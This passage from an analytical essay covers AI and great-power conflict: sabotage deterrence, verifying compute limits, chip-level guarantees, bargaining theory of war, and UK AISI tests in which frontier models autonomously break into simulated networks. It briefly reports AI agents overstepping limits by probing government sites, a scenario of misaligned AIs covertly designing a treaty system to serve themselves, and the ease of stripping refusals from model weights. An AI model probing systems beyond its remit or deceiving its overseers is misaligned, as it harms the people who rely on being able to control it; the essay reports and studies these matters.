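Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reviewed MAIM for RAND, an American research institute, and two of the three have also proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to discourage conflict by making its AI industry harder to disrupt, an approach inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

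MAIM needs data centres to stay vulnerable, so resilience works against it. The effect of resilience depends on who has it. If B is confident it would survive as an independent power after A reaches superintelligence, q falls and B has less reason to attack. If only A becomes resilient, B's sabotage is less likely to work. A bid for dominance then becomes safer for A, and B may decide to act early, while it still can. An American resilience programme would therefore probably need to include some help or assurance for China.

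### After several powers have very powerful AI

If MAIM works, it delays superintelligence, so it mostly concerns how rivals get through the years before then. It offers less once A and B both have superintelligence.

Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but according to Barnett a small cluster can run the finished model. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. If B destroyed the building where A trained its superintelligence, A could run a copy somewhere else.

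B could still slow the next generation, which might again need an enormous training run. It could also attack A's data centres to reduce how many copies A can run. Destroying half of them would cut A's capacity from 60 to 30, below B's 39. That would matter a great deal if resources decided the conflict, but less if intelligence did. But B would be attacking an economy that by then depended on AI, and A would presumably reply in kind, so at this stage MAIM becomes ordinary deterrence by punishment.

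The two sides also might not stay equally vulnerable. In 2025 both sides' defences depended largely on human engineers. Once AI does the attacking and defending, a small lead in AI could let A repair its own systems while it finds new holes in B's. MAIM would then no longer deter A from extending its lead, which is what it is meant to do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that wants the benefits of better AI would rather have its work inspected than sabotaged. If so, the threats are mainly a way to reach an agreement.

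### What an agreement would have to verify

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low under an agreed halt to advanced AI development. These ratings are their own judgment, and both authors favour the halt. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. They worry mainly about losing control of AI, but an agreement to stop one power from pulling away from another would need much the same checks.

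Barnett describes rules that would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Owners would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and governments would restrict research that made the limit easier to get around. People could keep using existing AI that wasn't dangerous.

B can trust this only if it knows that A has no large hidden stock of chips, so even an honest A would have to prove that it has none. Showing this is fairly easy today, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres. But some chips are in military sites that A won't want to open, and smuggled chips leave few records.

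B also has to know what the declared chips are doing. Ideally, monitors could tell training from ordinary use without exposing anything secret. If B didn't trust the monitors, A could disconnect its chips and let B's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but A would lose everything those chips earned.

Secret research is harder to find than secret chips. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. There are still few enough of them that others would probably notice if a dozen disappeared into a government laboratory, but tracking them stops working when AI can do the research.

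All these checks become much harder after someone has trained a very powerful model. Inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. So an agreement, like MAIM, can do much more to keep A and B from building superintelligence than from using it.

### Building the limits into the chips

New hardware might fix part of this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report how the chip was used without revealing the data, for example by confirming that it took no part in a large training run. A stricter version would block forbidden work, even on a stolen or smuggled chip.

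One power won't trust a processor that its rival designed. Ordinary commercial designs are probably not secure enough, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice. Or each side could supply its own processor, with every instruction passing through both and the chip locking if their outputs differed. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say this duplication might raise the cost from 5% to 10% of the chip.

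Inspectors would then have to watch the factories and exhaustively test a sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If A slipped 1,000 doctored chips into the supply, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 5,000 doctored chips, the chance would be more than 99%. Sampling therefore makes it risky to build a secret data centre out of doctored chips. It gives little protection against a thief copying a model out of the system, because that may take only one doctored chip, which the sample would miss 999 times in 1,000.

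Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees that such chips could help A give B. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop either side from getting far ahead, for instance by capping the size of models or requiring the leader to share them. A sovereignty guarantee would let A get ahead as long as it built nothing that threatened B's independence, such as a defence against B's nuclear missiles.

A would much rather give the sovereignty guarantee, which lets A keep its lead. B has good reason to refuse, because nobody can list in advance every invention that might make its missiles useless. By the time one appeared, B might be too far behind to object, and a promise by A not to exploit its dominance would be hard to enforce. B should therefore bargain for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while its armed forces still give it some leverage.

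One version of that guarantee resembles MAIM. The chips would run only with a licence that both sides had to keep renewing, so either could shut down much of the other's AI by withholding approval. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive form of the standoff. They expect states to use the veto mainly as leverage, to make a leader slow down or share what it has.

A veto like this would answer several objections to sabotage. B could stop A's project without firing anything, so w would be smaller and the threat easier to believe. The veto would work on chips running a finished AI as well as those training a new one, so it could keep restraining A and B after both had superintelligence. But it would give each side a new weapon, since B could switch off A's chips an hour before an invasion. It would also not cover the millions of existing chips that lack the processor, unless owners registered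 or retired them. And A would have to give B the power to switch off 60% of the world's AI capacity, which it would do only if it feared the alternatives more.

### Why governments might not agree

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties, although neither trusted the other. But those treaties came decades after the first attempt at nuclear control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after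 the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

On that reading, B won't sign an agreement that freezes A's lead. A has little reason to sign one that gives up its lead unless it also feels vulnerable. This is the best argument that threats and agreements depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues have no faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it. Barnett also thinks an agreement would need credible punishment behind it, including military force in an extreme case.

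Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how easily each could be undone. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model. Three of the four he considers reversible are political, namely the influence of AI companies, governments' refusal to accept inspections, and the lack of credible enforcement. So governments may change their minds, but by then the technical measures may no longer work. Because there may be no visible point of no return, he recommends acting early, starting with cheap steps such as tracking chips.

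Public support for limiting AI development could also fade. If hospitals, offices and armies come to depend on AI, a limit will seem like a big sacrifice, even if people can keep the AI they have. A war between the United States and China would make talks nearly impossible just when each side most wanted better weapons.

Solving alignment would remove one of the strongest reasons to agree, the fear that even the winner of a race would lose control of its AI. A and B would still fear war and what people like C might do, but A could now hope to win the race and keep control of its AI. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would also be worried enough to punish cheats. That is plausible when everyone fears the same catastrophe, but less so when A's main fear is that B will catch up.

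### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Firms with close rivals behave the same way in the race models.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide effort to control the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that. Independent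 evaluators could make hidden progress easier to see, but neither company promised to slow down. President Trump was unpersuaded, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as insisting that whoever wins AI wins.

Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord also calls for a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce its terms. It doesn't bind any Chinese company, so it can't reassure the US and Chinese governments about each other.

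OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and in late September it halted training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies gave up training time, so these pauses are better evidence of restraint than pledges are. But the companies were reacting to AI systems that had overstepped their limits, and each decided for itself when to stop, so the pauses are weak evidence that one power would hold back an obedient AI because a rival felt threatened by it.

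Governments had agreed only to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The next exchange is due by November. Barnett suggests that the two countries could begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become.

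## Why well-advised rivals might still fight

Two rivals should be able to avoid war by negotiating, because war destroys things that a deal would save. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight anyway. Greed, fear and the lack of a world government explain why states have disputes, but not why two states would fight over one when they could agree to the likely result of a war and avoid the damage.

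Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1. B has a 40% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.3 to B and 0.5 to A, so any settlement that gives B between 0.3 and 0.5 of the territory is better for both than fighting.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. They may know things about their own strength that they can't or won't reveal. They may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal later, which is called the commitment problem. Or what they both want may be impossible to divide.

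He set aside wars that leaders start by mistake, and wars that benefit a leader but harm other people. AI advisers could prevent many of these mistakes. Rendall and colleagues note that such advisers might be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead to miscalculation. But an intent-aligned AI won't stop a ruler who profits from war, because it serves the ruler. AI might make this kind of war more tempting. If robots did most of the fighting and the cost fell to 0.02 for each side, the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 0.2 to 0.04, and a small error about the odds could keep the two sides from reaching a deal.

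### Hidden strength

Suppose B has secretly found a flaw in A's air defences that raises B's chance of winning to 70%, while A still believes it is 40%. B now wants at least 60% of the territory, and A won't offer more than 50%. B could tell A about its advantage, but A would suspect a bluff, since B would make the same claim even if it had found nothing. B could prove it by describing the flaw, but A would then repair it. Cyberweapons often have this problem, because showing one to the enemy usually lets the enemy defend against it.

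AI might help by collecting better information and monitoring arms agreements. An AI trusted by two rivals, A and B, could study B's war plan and tell A only its odds of winning, but A would still learn that it had a serious weakness and start looking for it. Each side's own AI can't replace a neutral one, because B's AI will help B bluff if asked, and A's AI will take that into account. Excellent advice on both sides therefore doesn't give them the same facts.

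AI also makes strength harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way spies count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. One side might go into a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already crippled its forces. A and B could then both expect to win. A third party such as C could add forged evidence, and leaders in a crisis would have little time to sort through the output of their AI systems.

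Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps has a point about hidden strength, since a shorter period of confusion leaves less time for a fatal misjudgement. But a fast race also changes the balance of power quickly, which makes the commitment problem worse, and racing rivals have less reason to be open with each other.

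### Things that can't be divided

Some disputes are about things that lose their value when split, such as a holy site or the right to name a ruler. Fearon thought this was the weakest of his three reasons, because states can usually trade something else. If A keeps the holy site, it can pay B or give way in another dispute. AI could make such payments easier by creating far more wealth. But final authority over world affairs is hard to split, and money is poor compensation for a government that expects to lose its independence.

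When payment can't settle the dispute, A and B could hold a lottery. If B has a 40% chance of winning the war, they could give B a 40% chance of winning the lottery, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the lottery still has an army and may refuse to accept the result. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this makes indivisible stakes a case of the commitment problem.

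### When one side expects to grow weaker

Powell was mainly concerned with what happens when power is about to shift. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 in a later period, and a war now would settle who gets both. B's armed forces are strong, so B would win with probability 0.7 today. A is pulling ahead in AI, so B's chance will fall to 0.2 by the later period. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

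If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 of two prizes minus 0.1 in war losses, or 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the later period, A only has to match what B could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to B, so B attacks.

A also loses from this war, since it can expect only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting. If A gave B all of the first prize and 0.4 of the second, B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once B is weak, A can hand over 0.1 instead of 0.4, and B will have no better choice than to accept. B can foresee this. A perfect adviser on each side would arrive at the same numbers, and nobody has lied or misunderstood anything.

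A more destructive war changes the answer. The table shows what B can expect in each case.

| | War costs each side 0.1 | War costs each side 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| B fights now | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Best peace A can credibly offer | 1.1 | 1.0 |

If fighting reduced B's return by 0.5, B would never fight in the later period, because 0.2 − 0.5 is negative. A can therefore keep the whole second prize. B still prefers peace, because one full prize now is worth more to it than a ruinous war.

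How far B's power falls between one bargain and the next also matters. If the cost of fighting is 0.1 but B's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, B could get 0.4 by fighting later, so peace is worth up to 1.4 to B and it doesn't attack. A can make up for a modest decline by conceding more now, but not for a steep one, because it has only one prize to give away before B becomes weak. Fast AI progress is dangerous for this reason. If A gains in one year what would once have taken ten, it can offer B only one year of concessions instead of ten.

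Secure nuclear weapons help because A's missiles make attacking now more harmful to B, and B's missiles limit what A can take from B later. If A dared not push B below 0.4 of the second prize, peace would again be worth up to 1.4 to B, which is more than fighting would be worth even if the harm from war were only 0.1. The AI advance most dangerous to peace is therefore one that B expects to make its own missiles useless.

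Fearon, who also wrote a chapter for the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, doubts that such an advance is coming. He argues that AGI won't let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or stop every missile, partly because nobody can test such a system realistically and the rival can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or find other ways to deliver a bomb. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that leaders act on what they believe. B might attack because it thinks its missiles are about to become useless, even if Fearon is right that they aren't.

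### How likely a preventive attack is

Political scientists call B's attack preventive because B uses force now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could lead states to do this. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and rates the probability of war as low. It finds an attack somewhat more likely when a state wants to keep its own AGI monopoly than when it wants to stop a rival from getting one.

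That is consistent with Powell's example, in which the side falling behind attacks. A monopolist is also about to lose power, because its monopoly ends when the rival catches up. It has probably seen what AGI can do, so it doesn't have to act on a guess, and its AGI may also make the attack easier. Given the RAND finding, an attack by A is at least as big a worry as one by B.

According to Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, RAND's estimate of the odds of a preventive attack depends on how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The odds are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the shift to happen quickly and to give the first state to develop AGI a long-lasting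 lead.

Clark (2025) argued in *Import AI 430* that government advisers who explain how powerful AI may become could make leaders more likely to attack, but keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared.

Burdette also wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* with Mueller and two other RAND researchers. Besides preventive attacks, it considers whether AI could lead to war by tempting leaders with new military advantages, reducing the losses from fighting, causing unrest that leaders want to distract people from, starting fights by accident, or giving bad advice. According to RAND, they conclude that none of these is likely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and international institutions add protection.

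Other writers are more worried. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of concern about preventive war and the proposers of MAIM at the high end. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the premise behind much of this concern, which is that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect either the Communist Party to fall or the country to lose its status as a great power. The premise doesn't apply if Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, because the danger comes from the size of the gap.

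Much of the disagreement is about how long the loser would stay beaten. In the example, the two prizes are equally valuable, but the later one should count for more if B expects to be powerless for a long time. If the later prize is worth 2, fighting now gives B 0.7 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.6, even with a war cost of 0.5, whereas peace is still worth only 1.0. War would have to cost at least 1.1 for peace to hold. A full nuclear war might cost far more than that, which supports RAND's estimate, but a cyberattack that B expected to stay limited would cost less.

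B is also assumed to know when its power will collapse. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI being reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks threats to start one would make each side almost paranoid about the other. Unreliable intelligence could therefore prevent a planned attack while making a panicked one more likely.

RAND's estimate seems right for a nuclear-armed B that isn't sure superintelligence is coming. But some of that safety comes from leaders' doubts, and the planned dialogue between Washington and Beijing on superintelligence suggests that those doubts may be fading. If both governments came to believe that the first to build it would rule permanently, two of the conditions that RAND considers most dangerous would be in place.

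### How a leader might show restraint

A could reduce the danger by convincing B that it won't abuse its lead. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to do this, even if its AI made it easy. They see such a promise as in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would be terrible for it even if it won.

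A doesn't always have to remove all of B's fear. B may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that A is on course to get one, and that A would use it to trample B. If B thinks each of these is 50% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, it puts the chance of being trampled at 12.5%. Suppose B thinks being trampled would be ten times as bad as a preventive war. B should then attack only if that chance is above 10%. If A's promises lower the chance that it would use its advantage to trample B from 50% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 7.5%, and B can wait. The promises may not have to last forever, because B might expect to catch up.

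Promises backed by penalties have to overcome two difficulties. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem. A's promise is tested only when A is much stronger, and by then a penalty that looks severe today may hardly matter. A trillion-dollar fine is enormous now, but it would be minor in an economy a thousand times larger.

They call the second the type-shift problem. A's present leaders may sincerely want to leave B alone, but they could change their minds once they had overwhelming power, or new leaders might want something different. On the figures above, B puts the chance that A gets a decisive advantage at 25%. Even if B were sure that today's leaders meant well, it would attack if it thought there was more than a 40% chance that A would turn aggressive once dominant, because the combined risk would then exceed 10% (40% of 25%).

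A state can make a promise believable with a costly signal, an action that a state with bad intentions would find too expensive to copy. Spending money in advance doesn't work as a signal here. Say a preventive war would cost A 10, and dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive A but nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to prevent the war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 60 because it would also gain dominance. The aggressive A will match anything the restrained A is willing to spend, so B learns nothing. Patell and Guest show that later, ongoing costs fail for the same reason if A must pay them whatever it does.

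The loss has to depend on what A does. For example, A could make a public promise and lose its reputation if it broke the promise. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive A only if the loss is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 50 in the example. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a country that dominates the world can worry less about its reputation abroad.

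A deposit that A loses if it attacks would be more concrete. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a country that A doesn't control, while A continues to use them remotely. Suppose A put 20 of its 60 units of AI capacity there. If it attacked B, the host could destroy those chips and leave A with 40, about level with B's 39. A might try to seize the chips while attacking B, but it would then have to win in two places at once. A would also have to accept that a host country could destroy a third of its AI capacity. And A could build more chips at home until the deposit no longer mattered.

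A could try to make trampling impossible instead of just less worthwhile. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them for trampling.

A strictly intent-aligned AI wouldn't refuse, so A would have to build a system that disobeys it on this subject. Even if alignment is solved broadly enough for developers to make refusal reliable, B still has to know that the refusal is real. Anyone who has a model's files can now remove its refusals cheaply, and A would have the files. B would also have to know that A wasn't hiding another powerful AI. Even a well-behaved AI might make a scientific discovery that A's ordinary engineers could turn into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the guarantee of refusal. A guarantee that no later AI could undo would prevent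 such a successor, but it would also make mistakes permanent.

Some weaker measures need no new technology. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The US government could appoint officials with a record of caution, and let Congress see more of its secret weapons programmes. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, though the wording would need care. For example, a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Announcing new rules for AI weapons could frighten B by suggesting that A was about to have such weapons.

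Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can only be used in defence. A missile might stay locked until its sensors detected an attack, but A would have a reason to build sensors it could fool, and B would want a way to keep the missile locked. A missile that switches itself off when it enters B's airspace is simpler, since it only has to track its own position. B would still need proof that A had no ordinary missiles left, or at least too few to win with.

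Patell and Guest don't claim that any of these would satisfy B if it were certain that A wanted to trample it, but they think several together might be enough if B were unsure. That seems about right, and it is a reason to start early, while B is still unsure and A has less to gain from breaking its word.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software can be read, unlike a person's mind. In his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could help players cooperate. In his model, each player hands the decision to a program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

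In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier for a surprise attack, peace is worth 3 to each side, striking alone 4, striking together 1, and being struck without striking back 0. Suppose A and B both submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. The programs match, so both hold back and each side gets 3. If B submitted anything else, A's program would strike, and B would get 1 at most. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so they can keep the peace without trusting each other, in a game where ordinary players would both attack.

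This version is fragile, because one extra space in B's code would start a war. Caspar Oesterheld described a more forgiving program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). It holds back with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other side's program and copies its action. If both sides use it, each simulation can start another, but the chain ends after 20 steps on average, and both sides always hold back. Against a program that always strikes, it strikes 95% of the time, so the aggressor's expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15, much less than the 3 it would get from peace.

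Researchers have begun trying language models in games of this kind, but real states would face problems that the games leave out. A modern AI consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads ten lines of code. B would also need to know that the program it was shown is the one that controls A's weapons. Even if B understood all the code of an intent-aligned AI, that might not help much. B would learn that the AI will do whatever A's leaders want, but would still have to guess what they will want next year. The method works only if the leaders hand the decision over to a program that they can't change afterwards.

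### An AI that enforces the treaty

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes one way of doing this. The United States and China have their AI systems jointly design a new one, Consensus-1, that both countries can rely on to keep a peace treaty. The countries retire the systems that might break the treaty and gradually replace their chips with new ones that reveal any tampering and can run only Consensus-1.

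In the scenario's darker ending, the treaty is a sham because misaligned AIs design the new system to serve themselves. Aligned AIs wouldn't do that, but A's AI would hide an advantage for A in the design if A told it to, and B's AI would have to find it. If A's AI were much more capable than B's, B could never be confident that its own AI had found it. A joint design is therefore easiest to trust while the two sides are nearly equal, even though A would then have to sign before knowing how large its lead might become.

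The order in which A and B replace their chips also matters. If A replaced all its chips first, B could cheat while A was bound by the treaty. They could avoid this by replacing the same fraction at each step, since neither would then gain much by stopping halfway. After the first tenth, A would have 54 units of unrestricted capacity and B about 35.

If it worked, such a system would largely solve Powell's problem. A could promise B 0.4 of the second prize, and Consensus-1 would make sure B got it. But somebody has to decide what happens if the treaty is unfair or badly written. If both governments together can change it, a strong A may be able to bully B into agreeing, but if nobody can change it, they are stuck with its flaws.

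### Rushing to make threats first

Agents that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. In a 2019 post on the "commitment races problem", Kokotajlo argued that this could lead capable agents to bind themselves before they had thought carefully about what they were committing to.

Imagine that A and B are dividing something worth 1, and that war would leave both with 0. If neither makes a threat, they split it equally. If A first locks itself into going to war unless it gets 0.8, B's best choice is to accept 0.2. B could have done the same to A, so both want to be first. If both lock themselves in before either hears about the other's threat, they go to war.

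Both sides are strongly tempted to make the threat even when they know the danger. If B will make the threat with probability q, A can expect 0.8(1 − q) from making it and 0.5(1 − q) + 0.2q from waiting, so A does better by making it whenever q is below 0.6. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each makes the threat 60% of the time, and war follows 36% of the time.

In this game, unlike in most situations, finding out what a rival is doing before acting can be a disadvantage. A side that learns of the other's threat has to give in unless it has already bound itself not to. An intelligent AI might therefore advise its principal to commit quickly and stop listening to the rival. Governments have had some protection from this, because everyone knows that people can back down at the last moment. A machine that automatically carries out a threat removes that protection. The Soviet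 Union's "dead hand" system was an early step towards automatic nuclear retaliation, and Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, like B.

A threat is useless if the other side doesn't know about it, so a direct line between the two governments could prevent some clashes. They could also bind themselves to something milder, such as never demanding more than a fair share and never accepting less. If they agree on what is fair, they can each commit to this at any time without clashing. But A may think its fair share is 60%, in line with its AI capacity, while B thinks its own is half. Those demands add up to 110%, so the two would still go to war even if both sincerely promised to be fair.

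Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a partial remedy for this in 2013. B can sometimes accept a demand it considers unfair, but refuse often enough that A gains nothing by making it. If B accepts A's demand for 60% of the prize slightly less than five times in six, A can expect slightly less than half the prize on average, so it would do better to ask for half. This policy is sensible when a refusal only means a lost sale, but when it means war, B would be accepting a one in six chance of ruin to avoid giving up a tenth of the prize.

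## Whether attack beats defence when both sides have advanced AI

A country can be almost impossible to invade and still be easy to hack. North Korea's nuclear weapons keep foreign armies out, but they can't stop a computer virus or an epidemic. So it makes little sense to ask whether AI favours attack or defence in general. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines a balance only for a given aim, kind of conflict and set of opponents. One state might find it easy to steal a rival's files, hard to shut down its power stations and impossible to occupy its capital.

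Political scientists often describe the balance between attack and defence as a ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, so it may be different for large armies than for small ones.

They also distinguish the offence-defence balance from first-strike advantage, which is what a side gains by moving first. If two states both hide missiles in submarines, each can easily destroy the other's cities, but neither gains by striking first, because the other can still retaliate. Herd's scenario depends on a first-strike advantage.

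Making attack easier can sometimes leave the states involved better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger, because a small army can then deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and any war is also large. If attack has a big advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. That last result may hold for a quick seizure of territory, but it offers little reassurance about a nuclear war or a pandemic.

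### What happens when both sides invest more

AI could multiply the effort both sides put into a conflict, for instance by giving each a million tireless programmers. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that when both sides increase their effort, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later.

Suppose a border has ten crossing points. Each point can hold one unit of troops from each side, and an attacker has to outnumber the defender two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point, and 0.8 units of the attacking force get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. But with five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and none of the attackers get through.

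The same thing can happen with software. An attacker wants flaws that the defender hasn't found, which security researchers call zero-days. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds a of them at random while the defender finds d, the attacker can expect a × (N − d)/N usable flaws. For a program with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
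|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left. This pattern appears wherever the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and full cover at a point is enough to stop an attack there.

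A defender may have to find nearly all the flaws in its software before it is safe from a small attacker. Suppose A's software has 6,000 flaws, and A searches for them 60 times as hard as the attacker, C. If A finds half of the flaws, C finds 50, including 25 that A has missed. If A finds 90%, C still has nine that A has missed. Even if A finds 99%, C can expect to have about one, and one may be enough to get in.

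Those numbers apply only if the two searches are independent. If A and C used similar AI tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help A. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add, and it treats every flaw the defender finds as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defender would win in the long run if its tools found a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced them. They don't know how long attackers would have the advantage before that.

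### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

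A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February, AISI had estimated from separate tests of shorter tasks that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months. Both new models beat even the faster trend, but AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of them, so it couldn't determine the upper limit on the length of task they could complete.

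The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

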